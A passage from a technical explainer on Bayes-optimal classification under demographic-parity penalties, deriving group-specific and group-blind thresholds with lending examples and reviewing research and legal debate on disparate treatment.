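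A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, but this one has counterexamples. Let the penalty be the average probability of a *correct* decision, which is 1 minus the average 0–1 loss. The weighted sum is then

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × (1 − loss) = λ + (1 − 2λ) × loss.

For λ below 1/2, the loss still has a positive coefficient, so the Bayes rule is unchanged, even though the penalty alone favours the opposite decision for everyone. The theorem's overlap assumption seems intended to exclude such reversals, but this example satisfies it. If everyone's probability is exactly 1/2, all lists tie under the loss, the penalty and their sum, so each list has the shared point that the assumption requires. The assumption would exclude this example only if it required overlap across a whole region of probabilities.

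Even that would not be enough. Suppose the lender penalises only the amount by which a group's average loss exceeds 0.40. The Bayes treatments minimise each group's loss, so they always minimise this penalty too, and adding it leaves the Bayes rule unchanged. But other lists often minimise the penalty as well. For example, a loan to b2 would raise group b's average loss to 0.3625, which still incurs no penalty. The penalty alone and the loss therefore have different optimal lists, contrary to the theorem. The overlap is also no longer a single point, because any list minimises the loss, the penalty and their sum when each outcome is nearly certain to match its treatment. Requiring a single optimal list for almost every set of probabilities would exclude this penalty, but it would also exclude the parity gap, since lending to everyone always ties with refusing everyone.

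A penalty is harmless at every λ between 0 and 1 if and only if the Bayes lists are always among the lists that minimise it. This weaker condition is sufficient because the proof of the theorem's first half still applies. It is necessary because, if a Bayes list fails to minimise the penalty for some set of probabilities, another list has a smaller penalty and therefore a lower total loss once λ is close enough to 1.

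The parity gap fails this test, and penalising it can change the Bayes rule even at small λ. If everyone in group a has a probability of 1/2 + ε and everyone in group b has a probability of 1/2 − ε, for a small ε > 0, the Bayes rule approves all of group a and none of group b, so the gap is 1. Approving everyone instead raises the average loss by 2επ_b and removes the gap, which lowers the penalised objective if 2επ_b < w. For any λ above 0, a small enough ε satisfies this. With groups of equal size, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are close enough for the penalty to change the decisions at λ = 0.02.

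## In a large population each group gets its own threshold

In a large population, one loan barely changes a group's approval rate, so choosing everyone's treatment jointly reduces to choosing one threshold for each group.

The derivation is for a group-aware rule; a group-blind rule has a different formula. The derivation also assumes that probabilities vary smoothly within each group, so that no sizeable block of people shares exactly the same probability. Group a is the group with the higher approval rate under the Bayes rule.

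### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose there are n applicants. Lending to someone with repayment probability η, instead of refusing them, changes the expected number of mistakes by (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η, and the average loss by (1 − 2η)/n. The loan also raises the approval rate of the applicant's group. Group a has π_a × n members, so a loan to one of them widens the gap by 1/(π_a × n), while a loan to a member of group b narrows it by 1/(π_b × n).

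While group a has the higher rate, a loan in group a is worth making if it lowers the average loss by more than it adds to the penalty. In group b, a loan is worth making even if it raises the average loss, as long as it saves more than that in penalty. The n cancels from both conditions, which leaves:

- in group a, lend if η > 1/2 + w/(2π_a);
- in group b, lend if η > 1/2 − w/(2π_b).

If w is large, these thresholds overshoot and give group b the higher rate. The lender should instead stop where the two rates meet. The full rule therefore replaces w with a number τ:

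- in group a, lend if η > 1/2 + τ/(2π_a);
- in group b, lend if η > 1/2 − τ/(2π_b).

Here τ equals w until the gap closes. For any larger w, τ stays at the value that closes the gap.

No other rule has a lower penalised loss than the threshold rule. Since τ is never more than w, the penalty on any rule is at least τ times its signed gap (group a's rate minus group b's). The average loss plus τ times the signed gap is a sum with one term per person, and the two thresholds minimise every term. The threshold rule's penalty equals τ times its signed gap, because either τ = w or the gap is zero, so its penalised loss equals this minimum.

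With equal shares, the thresholds before parity are 1/2 + w and 1/2 − w. They match the limits for two applicants and give the weights at which b2 and b3 gained loans among the eight applicants.

Until the two groups' rates are equal, the thresholds depend only on w and the group shares. Other applicants' probabilities affect the decision about a person only by determining which group has the higher rate and whether the rates still differ. Once the rates are equal, τ depends on the probabilities in both groups.

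A moderate penalty weight is always enough to reach parity. The threshold for group a would reach 1 at w = π_a, so that nobody in the group got a loan, and the threshold for group b would reach 0 at w = π_b, so that everybody in the group did. The gap must therefore close before w exceeds the smaller group's share of the population. That share is at most 1/2, so λ never has to exceed 1/3. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, λ never has to exceed 1/11.

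With the unequal error costs from the two-person case, c replaces 1/2 in both thresholds.

### An example with evenly spread probabilities

Suppose the groups are equally large. Repayment probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1 in group a and between 0 and 0.8 in group b.

The Bayes rule approves everyone above 0.5. That is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of group a and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group b, a gap of 25 percentage points. The expected error rate is 28.75% in both groups. With the penalty, the thresholds are 0.5 + τ and 0.5 − τ, so

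- the gap is 0.25 − 2.5τ;
- the error rate is 0.2875 + 1.25τ².

The gap reaches zero at τ = 0.1, which corresponds to w = 0.1 and λ = 1/11.

| λ | Threshold in a | Threshold in b | Approved in a | Approved in b | Gap (points) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 | 28.75% |
| 1/21 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 56.25% | 43.75% | 12.5 | 29.06% |
| 1/11 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 30.00% |
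| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 30.00% |

Full parity raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points. At λ = 1/21, the lender has removed half the gap with an increase of about 0.31 points, a quarter of the full increase. The first decisions to change are for people with probabilities near 0.5, and changing each of these adds almost no expected mistakes. The last are for people with probabilities near 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b, and changing each of these adds 0.2 expected mistakes.

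In this example, the rule changes with λ only below 0.091 (bottom row). A developer who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will therefore get the same rule every time and may conclude that the weight has no effect.

The two groups here have different average probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, but approval rates can differ even when the averages are the same. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, illustrate this with simulated groups that differ only in spread. For instance, if group a is uniform between 0 and 0.8 and group b is uniform between 0.3 and 0.5, both average 0.4, but the Bayes rule approves 37.5% of group a and nobody in group b. If the groups are the same size, parity then requires thresholds of 0.56 for group a and 0.44 for group b, which approve 30% of each.

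The same paper estimates the effect of separate thresholds using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. There the positive decision is unwelcome, since it means detention before trial, and the probability is of a violent offence. A single threshold that detained the riskiest 30% of defendants would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Separate thresholds that closed this gap, while still detaining 30% overall, raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9%. That estimate counts arrests for violent crime within two years.

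### Why the smaller group's threshold moves further

If group a makes up 80% of the population and group b 20%, the same calculation gives τ = 0.064. The thresholds at parity are 0.5 + 0.064/1.6 = 0.54 for group a and 0.5 − 0.064/0.4 = 0.34 for group b. The classifier then approves 57.5% of each group, and the error rate rises from 28.75% to 29.55%.

The thresholds must be 0.2 apart, as they were with equal shares, because group a's probabilities have the same spread as group b's but are 0.2 higher. The shares determine only where the pair lies. Moving group b's threshold changes the decision for fewer people for the same change in the rate, so the lender moves that threshold four times as far.

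Chen (2022), in *A short note on the algorithmic fairness*, first considers moving both thresholds by the same amount. With shares of 80% and 20%, this would again give thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, and raise the error rate by 1.25 points instead of 0.8. Chen then lets the two thresholds move separately and gives an expression for the extra error, but leaves open whether the best combination has a simple form.

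The two thresholds are determined up to one unknown number, because the distance one moves from 1/2 fixes the distance the other moves. Call these distances s_a and s_b, and let π_a and π_b be the groups' shares of the population. Slightly lowering group a's approval rate raises average loss by 2π_a × s_a per unit, and slightly raising group b's raises it by 2π_b × s_b per unit. If one of these amounts were smaller, the lender could make more of that change and less of the other, keeping the gap the same with a lower average loss. At the optimum, therefore, π_a × s_a = π_b × s_b. The number of people near each threshold affects how far it has to move, but not the ratio of s_a to s_b.

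The average of the two thresholds, weighted by group share, is therefore always 1/2. In the example, 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.5. This condition is already implicit in a proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They show that if a rule must make the positive decision for the same fraction of every group, the best fraction is the one at which the next people to be added have an average probability equal to the ordinary threshold.

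Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng later gave an explicit formula in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022). For any permitted gap, the thresholds are 1/2 ± t/(2 × group share), where t plays the role of τ. Their 2024 paper, which largely supersedes that report, derives the same result for a wider family of fairness measures. Both papers use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing about how to maximize correct detections while limiting false alarms. Here the lender maximizes accuracy while limiting the gap, so it approves people whose contribution to accuracy is large enough relative to their contribution to the gap.

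The 2024 paper's general theorem is a more reliable source for the thresholds than its corollary for demographic parity, which omits a factor of 1/2. In the corollary, Zeng and colleagues print the shift as t divided by the group share, although their definition of t includes the factor. In the example with equal shares, the printed formula would give thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3. Approval rates would then be 37.5% for group a and 62.5% for group b, which reverses the original gap instead of closing it. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) restates the formula with the factor included.

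### Estimating the thresholds from data

A lender who doesn't know η can train an ordinary model to estimate it, then use the formula for post-processing by searching for τ. The estimated gap never grows as τ rises from zero to its value at parity, so Zeng and colleagues search by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer.

The lender can set τ using applicants whose repayment outcomes are still unknown, because the gap depends only on the decisions and the groups. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, train the model on one set of data with outcomes and adjust the decisions on another set without them. They also extend the rule to more than two possible decisions. For each decision, their method multiplies the group's share by the decision's probability and shifts the result by an amount that depends on the group.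 It then picks the decision with the highest score.

Menon and Williamson point out that changing λ later does not require a new model, because only the thresholds change. For a model that outputs log-odds instead of probabilities, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* converts the thresholds to log-odds. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.41 and −0.41, compared with 0 for the Bayes rule.

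These methods depend on good probability estimates near the thresholds. If the model overestimates the probability for everyone in group b by 0.05, the search will still equalise the approval rates, but at the wrong pair of thresholds. The lender will then make more mistakes than necessary and will not be able to detect this from the measured gap in approval rates.

### Absolute and squared gaps

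Developers sometimes penalise the square of the gap, which has no kink at zero. The two penalties lead to different rules at the same weight.

With the absolute gap, narrowing the gap by one point reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the gap is large or nearly closed. In the example, closing the last sliver of the gap raises the average loss by 0.1 units per unit of gap, so the lender closes it once w exceeds 0.1. Going further would open a gap in the other direction and increase both the loss and the penalty, so the lender stays at exact parity.

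With the squared gap, the saving shrinks as the gap does. Narrowing a gap of size g by a small amount saves 2wg per unit, so the thresholds follow the same formula with τ = 2wg. Exact parity would mean g = 0 and therefore τ = 0. But τ = 0 gives the Bayes rule, which has a gap of 25 points. The lender must therefore stop short of parity at every λ below 1. In the example with equal shares, combining τ = 2wg with g = 0.25 − 2.5τ gives

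g = 0.25/(1 + 5w).

| λ | w | Gap with absolute penalty (points) | Gap with squared penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/21 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| 1/11 | 0.1 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0.05 |

The squared penalty needs a λ of about 0.83 to reduce the gap to one point. The absolute penalty closes the gap completely at a λ of 0.091.

At the margin, the squared penalty has more effect than the absolute penalty when the gap exceeds 50 points, since 2wg is then greater than w, and less when the gap is smaller. Because its effect shrinks with the gap, it may suit a lender who regards a gap of one or two points as unimportant. A lender who wants exact parity would do better with the absolute penalty or a limit on the gap.

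### Penalties and limits give the same rules

The same thresholds also solve the version of the problem with a limit δ on the gap. In the example with equal shares, the lowest achievable error rate for a gap of δ is

0.2875 + 0.2 × (0.25 − δ)², for δ between 0 and 0.25.

This curve of best achievable combinations is the *frontier*. If the lender tightens the limit δ slightly, the error rate rises by 0.4 × (0.25 − δ) per unit of reduction in the gap. This equals τ, so τ is the rate at which average loss rises as the gap narrows. The penalised rule narrows the gap until τ reaches w. A limit of 12.5 points therefore gives the same rule as λ = 1/21, and a limit of 5 points the same rule as a λ of about 0.074.

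The match is not one-to-one at the ends. Every λ from 1/11 up to but not including 1 corresponds to a limit of zero, and every limit of 25 points or more corresponds to λ = 0. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* calls the two versions the λ-fair and the δ-fair classifier.

Researchers had used separate thresholds for each group without proving that they were optimal. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that they are optimal under exact parity, but gave no formula for them. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, extended the result to partial parity. Their weighted objective also produces one constant threshold per group when the rule may use group membership.

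The weight on the fairness measure in Menon and Williamson's 2017 preprint equals the distance between the two thresholds if the lender sets the measure's cost parameter to group a's share. At parity in the example, this weight is 0.2 both with equal shares and with shares of 80% and 20%. Finocchiaro's λ is 0.091 in the first case and 0.060 in the second.

The formula by Zeng and colleagues links the penalty weight to a chosen gap. Denis and colleagues also prove directly that for every limit on the gap, there is a penalised objective with the same optimal rules. If the Bayes rule's gap exceeds the limit, the best permitted rule has a gap equal to the limit.

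The equivalence relies on the frontier being convex, which means that each further equal reduction in the gap raises the error rate by at least as much as the one before. Menon and Williamson prove this for the parity gap, as do Zeng and colleagues. It holds because the lender could toss a coin for each applicant to decide which of two rules to apply. The mixture's error rate would be the average of the two rules' error rates, and its gap would be at most the average of their gaps. The best rule for that gap must have an error rate no higher than the mixture's, so the frontier cannot rise above a straight line between two of its points.

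But part of the frontier may be a straight line, and then a single weight corresponds to many gaps. This happens if we scale up the earlier list of three applicants (one in group a with 0.65, two in group b with 0.40) to a large population. The penalised rule still jumps from a gap of 1 to a gap of 0 at w = 0.1, and at exactly that weight, approving any fraction of group a is equally good. A lender who wants a gap of 0.5 can get it by setting a limit on the gap, but no penalty weight makes 0.5 the only optimal gap. Menon and Williamson warn in an appendix that, in such cases, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value, but some solutions of the penalised problem may not solve the constrained one.

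The choice between a penalty and a limit also matters to a lender who expects its applicants to change, because the gap can grow under a penalty with a fixed weight, while a limit caps it. Suppose the lender in the example with equal shares uses λ = 1/21, and group b's probabilities later fall, so that they are uniform between 0 and 0.6. The thresholds stay at 0.55 and 0.45, and the gap grows from 12.5 to 31.25 points. To keep the gap at 12.5 points, a lender with a limit would have to move the thresholds to about 0.61 and 0.39.

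### Small groups and tied probabilities

With a short list of applicants, the lender still approves the most promising applicants in each group first. If it approved someone and refused a more promising applicant in the same group, swapping the two would reduce the expected number of mistakes without changing the gap in approval rates. So the lender only has to choose how many loans each group gets. For two groups of four, this leaves 5 × 5 = 25 combinations to compare instead of 256.

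Exact parity may be hard to reach with groups this small. Suppose a4, with a probability of 0.30, belonged to group b instead of group a. Group a would then have three members, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65, and group b would have five, with 0.70, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The approval rate would have to be a multiple of one third in group a and of one fifth in group b. These rates match only at 0% and 100%, so the lender could achieve parity only by approving everyone or no one.

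| Loans in a | Loans in b | Gap | Average loss | Best for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.2875 | up to 0.059 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.3000 | 0.059 to 0.101 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.3375 | 0.101 to 0.111 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.3625 | 0.111 to 0.568 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.4500 | above 0.568 |

The first three changes follow the threshold formula with shares of 3/8 and 5/8. After that, the gap is 1/15, the smallest possible nonzero value. The lender keeps these decisions over a wide range of weights, then jumps to approving all eight applicants, including one with only a 20% chance of repaying.

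The lender could also equalise the rates with a lottery, giving the applicant whose probability is 0.80 an 80% chance of approval and leaving the other decisions as they are in the fourth row. Group a's expected approval rate would then be (1 + 0.8)/3 = 60%, the same as group b's. The average loss would be 0.3775 instead of 0.45, and the lottery would be optimal for every λ from about 0.184 up to 1. At that weight, group a's threshold is exactly 0.80, the probability of the applicant in the lottery.

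However, the lottery equalises only the chances of approval. After the draw, group a has an approval rate of either 67% or 33%, compared with 60% in group b. The average gap is then about 0.11, compared with 0.07 without a lottery. If the penalty applied to the gap after the draw, randomising could never improve on the best fixed decisions, because its expected penalised loss would be an average of the penalised losses from several fixed sets of decisions. The lottery therefore helps only a lender who measures parity by each person's chance of a loan. It also means an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying might lose the loan in the draw.

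In larger groups, the lender hardly needs a lottery as long as few people have the same probability. With groups of 300 and 500 people, it can make any number of loans in the first group and find a number in the second that brings the rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

Ties can still matter in a large population, for example when a model assigns everyone a score from 1 to 10. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) extended the threshold result of Corbett-Davies and colleagues to such cases. The best rule still has one threshold per group, but it may have to randomise among people who are exactly on their group's threshold. The 2022 report by Zeng and colleagues covered ties for any permitted gap.

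In Alabdulmohsin's example, restated in terms of loans, half the applicants are certain to default, a third have an even chance of repaying and a sixth are certain to repay. The certain defaulters are split equally between two groups. Everyone with an even chance is in the first group, and everyone certain to repay is in the second. The lender should approve those who are certain to repay, who make up 40% of the second group, and refuse those who are certain to default. To approve 40% of the first group too, it must approve a random 70% of the applicants with an even chance. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because for these applicants lending and refusing are equally likely to be mistakes. The paper gives the fraction as 1/2, but that equalises the number of loans in each group, and the approval rates would be 29% and 40%.

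Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that probabilities vary smoothly, and argue that slight smoothing can make any distribution meet this assumption. Similarly, in practice, Denis and colleagues add a small random number to each estimated probability before setting the thresholds. These random numbers act as the lottery by determining which of two applicants with the same estimate gets the loan.

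## The rule when group membership is hidden at decision time

A lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to, or the law may forbid using that information in a decision. Applications still contain clues, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. If the lender's past data include group membership, it can estimate how strongly each clue indicates membership in a group, and the best group-blind rule depends on those estimates.

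### Deriving the group-blind rule

Let q(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x belongs to group a. As before, group a is the group with the higher approval rate under the Bayes rule. The Bayes rule now uses η(x), the probability of repayment given the features alone.

A loan to an applicant with features x changes the average loss by (1 − 2η(x))/n, as it did for the group-aware lender. Its effect on the gap is now uncertain. With probability q(x) the applicant is in group a, and the loan widens the gap by 1/(π_a × n). Otherwise the applicant is in group b, and the loan narrows it by 1/(π_b × n). On average, the loan therefore widens the gap by

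(1/n) × [q(x)/π_a − (1 − q(x))/π_b] = (1/n) × (q(x) − π_a)/(π_a × π_b).

This is positive when the applicant is more likely than a randomly chosen person to belong to group a. The loan is worth making if the change in average loss plus τ times the change in the gap is negative, which gives the rule:

lend if η(x) > 1/2 + τ × (q(x) − π_a)/(2π_a × π_b).

Again, τ equals w until the gap closes and then stays at the value that closes it. The earlier proof of optimality also applies here, because the average loss plus τ times the signed gap is still a sum with one term per person.

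Menon and Williamson derived this rule in a more general form, in which the lender approves an applicant if η(x) − c − λ(q(x) − c̄) is positive. Setting c = 1/2, c̄ = π_a and their λ = τ/(2π_a × π_b) gives the version above. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* states both the group-blind and group-aware rules. The group-blind rule replaces group membership in the fairness term with the probability of membership.

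If the features reveal the group, q(x) is 1 or 0, and the thresholds are 1/2 + τ/(2π_a) and 1/2 − τ/(2π_b) respectively, the same as for a group-aware lender. For any other applicant, the threshold is an average of those two, weighted by q(x) and 1 − q(x). If an applicant's features carry no information about the group, the threshold stays at the Bayes value of 1/2.

### Reordering within a group

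With equal shares and τ = 0.1, the two group-aware thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, and the group-blind threshold is 0.4 + 0.2 × q(x). If two applicants each have a 55% chance of repaying, but q is 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, their thresholds are 0.58 and 0.44, so the lender refuses the first and approves the second. The Bayes rule would approve both.

One in ten people with q = 0.9 belongs to group b. They face the higher threshold because they resemble members of group a, even though the penalty is there to raise group b's approval rate. This can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Maria and Julia both belong to group b:

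| Applicant | η | q | Bayes treatment | Group-blind threshold | Group-blind treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Julia | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |

Maria is more likely to repay, but only Julia gets a loan. A group-aware lender with the same τ would apply a threshold of 0.4 to both women and approve both. Such a lender never favors an applicant over someone from the same group who is more likely to repay.

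Such reversals are hard to avoid. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) study the best group-blind rule under exact parity, assuming that no one's features determine their group. They prove that, compared with the Bayes rule, this rule either only adds positive decisions, only removes them, or produces a reversal like Maria and Julia's. People with any given set of features include members of both groups, so if some people lose loans and others gain them, each group has members who lose loans and members who gain them.

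Divol and Gaucher also consider numerical predictions, such as a candidate's salary. If the Bayes predictions differ in distribution between the groups, no group-blind predictor that satisfies parity can keep the Bayes ranking within each group. If one did, its predictions would be an increasing function of the Bayes predictions for everyone, because the two groups share the same combinations of features. If its predictions then had the same distribution in both groups, as parity requires, the Bayes predictions would too, which contradicts the assumption. New ties count as a failure to keep the ranking, so the theorem also covers a predictor that gives everyone the same prediction.

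If a group-aware lender assigns a higher cost to defaults while keeping exact parity, it raises both thresholds, but a group-blind lender may have to lower the threshold for some applicants. Suppose its higher standards exclude a large block of applicants who are slightly more likely than average to be in group b. To restore parity, the lender has to favour applicants whose features point strongly to group b. Their threshold can end up lower than before, so the lender approves someone it used to refuse, even though it has become more cautious. Divol and Gaucher call a problem "nested" if this never happens. A lender can get the best fair decisions at every error cost by computing one fair score per applicant and moving a single cut-off only if the problem is nested.

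### Why parity costs more when the group is hidden

Suppose half the applicants live in the north of a city and half in the south. Repayment probabilities are uniform between 0.2 and 1 in the north, like group a's in the earlier example, and uniform between 0 and 0.8 in the south, like group b's. The two groups are equally large, but group a is concentrated in the north. Within each neighbourhood, both groups have the same distribution of repayment probabilities.

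A group-blind lender can equalize approval rates between the groups only by equalizing them between the neighbourhoods. As in the earlier example, this takes thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 and raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points, however weakly neighbourhood is related to group. A group-aware lender needs a smaller adjustment when the groups are more mixed across neighbourhoods, because their approval rates are already closer.

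| Group a's share of the north | Gap under the Bayes rule (points) | λ at which the group-blind gap closes | Rise in error rate at parity, group-blind (points) | Rise in error rate at parity, group-aware (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 0.09 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.11 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 10 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, 45% of the people who face the higher threshold belong to group b. The group-blind lender loses as much accuracy removing a 2.5-point gap as it would removing a 25-point gap.

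A lender with a modest penalty would not go that far. At λ = 1/11, which brings full parity in the top row, the thresholds in the bottom row move only to 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 2.25. The earlier result that λ never has to exceed 1/3 therefore holds only for group-aware rules. Menon and Williamson observe that a fairness requirement has less effect when features carry little information about the group. This is true for a lender who tolerates a gap of, say, five points and could keep the Bayes rule in the bottom row, but not for one who insists on exact parity.

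If the lender guesses each applicant's group and then applies the group-aware thresholds, a gap in approval rates remains. When group a makes up 90% of the north, those thresholds are 0.58 and 0.42. If the lender treats every northerner as a member of group a and every southerner as a member of group b, it approves 52.5% of the north and 47.5% of the south, which leaves a gap of 4 percentage points between the groups. The thresholds would close the gap if every applicant got the right one, but a tenth of each group gets the other group's threshold.

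*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shortcut generally fails for numerical predictions too. The paper derives the best group-blind predictions under a penalty instead of a strict parity requirement. The method pairs people whose features point to different groups and determines how far to move each pair's predictions together. One penalty, based on total variation distance, gives both members of a pair the same prediction if doing so lowers the penalty by more than the accuracy lost, and otherwise leaves their predictions unchanged. Another, based on squared distance, moves every pair's predictions part of the way together. The method also covers lenders with a noisy record of group membership, who can treat the record as another feature. The more accurate the record is, the closer the resulting rule comes to the group-aware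 one.

### Which Bayes decisions to reverse

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, express the group-blind rule as a list of Bayes decisions to reverse. They give each applicant a *bias score*, the ratio of two quantities:

- how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap, which is (q − π_a)/(π_a × π_b) for someone the Bayes rule approves and the negative of that for someone it refuses;
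- how confident the Bayes rule is in the decision, which is |2η − 1|.

The denominator is also the expected number of extra mistakes from a reversal, so the score measures how much of the gap the lender can remove per extra mistake. The lender should reverse a decision if its score is above 1/τ, which is 10 when τ = 0.1. Maria's score is 1.6/0.1 = 16 and Julia's is 1.2/0.1 = 12, so the lender reverses both decisions. If Maria had a 65% chance of repaying, her score would be 1.6/0.3 ≈ 5.3 and she would keep her loan.

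A stricter limit on the gap lowers the cut-off, which adds reversals without undoing earlier ones. If the lender has to limit the gap for both gender and race, each applicant has two scores, and the lender reverses a decision when a weighted sum of them exceeds 1.

To use either version of the rule, a lender needs estimates of η and q. It can get them by training one ordinary model to predict repayment and another to predict group membership. Menon and Williamson did this with logistic regression on a German credit dataset, where the groups were people above 25 and everyone else. They compared this approach with an earlier method that trains a single model on a surrogate for the parity gap. At high levels of fairness, the pair of models generally had the lower balanced error, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

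Chen and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. Adult Census covers about 45,000 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. COMPAS covers 5,278 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. They set limits of 10%, 5% and 1% on the gap. On both datasets, their method was more accurate than a method that trains with a surrogate constraint. On COMPAS, it did worse than a post-processing method that uses race when making decisions. Its gaps in the COMPAS test data also differed noticeably from the limits, which they attribute to having data on only 1,056 people to set the cut-off.

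A lender can achieve parity even with poor estimates of q, because it sets the cut-off on a separate sample in which it knows everyone's group and can measure the actual gap. Chen and colleagues prove that, with this procedure, errors in the two models reduce accuracy, while the amount by which the gap exceeds its limit depends mainly on the sample's size. A lender with no group labels could not use this procedure.

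### Networks that infer the group without instructions to do so

Developers who train a single model with a parity penalty usually don't build an estimate of q, but the model may still learn one because the best rule depends on q. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) raised this as an objection to methods that use group membership in training but not in decisions. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, summarise the argument that if the features determine the group exactly, a sufficiently flexible model can reconstruct the group and make the same decisions as a group-aware model.

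In a synthetic experiment by Lipton and colleagues, a classifier discriminated by hair length, which stood in for gender. In the threshold formula, hair length can change q even if it is irrelevant to the outcome, so two women with the same qualifications can receive different decisions because one has short hair. Divol and Gaucher say simulations in the same work gave evidence that group-blind methods often lose more accuracy than necessary to achieve fairness and may discriminate within groups. Lipton and colleagues concluded that it is better for a developer who wants equal rates to use group membership openly, with a threshold for each group.

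Lohaus and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". From nine of these labels they formed all 72 ordered pairs, with one label as the target and the other as the protected attribute. For each pair, they trained the image-recognition network ResNet50 at twelve penalty weights, using a smooth version of the squared parity gap as the penalty. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the values in the network's last layer.

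This second classifier became more accurate as the penalty grew, the opposite of what should have happened if penalised networks hid group membership. The correlation between penalty weight and its accuracy was positive for 71 of the 72 pairs, and statistically significant for 62. With "attractive" as the target and "male" as the protected attribute, its accuracy rose by about eight percentage points, to 98%.

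A network may not use gender in its decisions even if a classifier can predict gender from the network's last layer. To test whether the penalised networks used it, the researchers trained another network with two outputs, or "heads", one for the target and one for the protected attribute. They then looked for a weighted sum of the two outputs that would reproduce each penalised network's decisions. This sum has the same form as the group-blind rule, which also combines an estimate of the outcome with an estimate of the group. For the "attractive" task, the sum matched the penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did.

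They then replaced each person's value on the gender output with the median value for the other gender. In the networks with the smallest gaps, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network from a new random start. It changed up to 35% for a method that changes the training labels instead of adding a penalty. With "smiling" as the target, the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, and few decisions changed.

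This is good evidence that penalised networks can depend on inferred gender, though the replacement was made in the reconstruction, not in the penalised network. Retraining a network can also change the decision an individual receives, so the experiment cannot establish that gender changed any particular person's decision. Gender is also unusually easy to infer from a photograph. When the features are less predictive of the group, more people get the threshold meant for the other group.

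The two-headed network also reduced the gap more reliably than the penalty did. With "male" as the protected attribute, Lohaus and colleagues tried, for each of eight targets, to find a model that cut the original gap by 80%. The penalty produced such a model for only one target. The two-headed network and group-specific thresholds both did so for all eight, with similar accuracy.

### Does a group-blind rule treat the groups differently?

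US discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating people differently because of their group, from *disparate impact*, which is a neutral practice that puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. A parity penalty is meant to address disparate impact, but critics argue that it produces disparate treatment.

The argument for calling the rule neutral is that it always gives two applicants with identical features the same decision, whatever their groups. Lohaus and colleagues cite several machine-learning papers that claim on these grounds to avoid disparate treatment. They also describe a legal argument by Joshua Kroll and colleagues that building non-discrimination into a system's design is safer than correcting scores by race afterwards.

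The case against is that a rule can depend on group membership without having it as an input. When group a makes up 90% of the north, the group-blind thresholds at parity are 0.6 in the north and 0.4 elsewhere. Members of group a therefore face an average threshold of 0.58 and members of group b one of 0.42, which are the thresholds a group-aware lender would use. On average, the groups face the same difference in standards under both rules, and the group-blind lender merely applies it less accurately. Neighbourhood affects the threshold only because it predicts the group, since η already includes any bearing it has on repayment.

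Lohaus and colleagues make the legal version of this argument. US courts accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as proof that similarly situated employees outside the plaintiff's group received systematically better treatment. Lohaus and colleagues argue that if a penalised network makes nearly the same decisions as a model designed to adjust scores by inferred gender, courts should judge both alike. In their view, Kroll's argument depends on nobody knowing how the network reaches its decisions.

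Other legal scholars disagree about whether it matters that the group is absent from the inputs. Jason Bent argues that using race in training together with any fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Deborah Hellman also focuses on intent, but thinks that using a protected attribute can sometimes be acceptable, even at decision time. A developer might also argue that people with similar scores are not "similarly situated" if the scores come from biased labels. Lohaus and colleagues accept this argument only in narrow circumstances and say there is no general answer, because the outcome depends on the system and its data.

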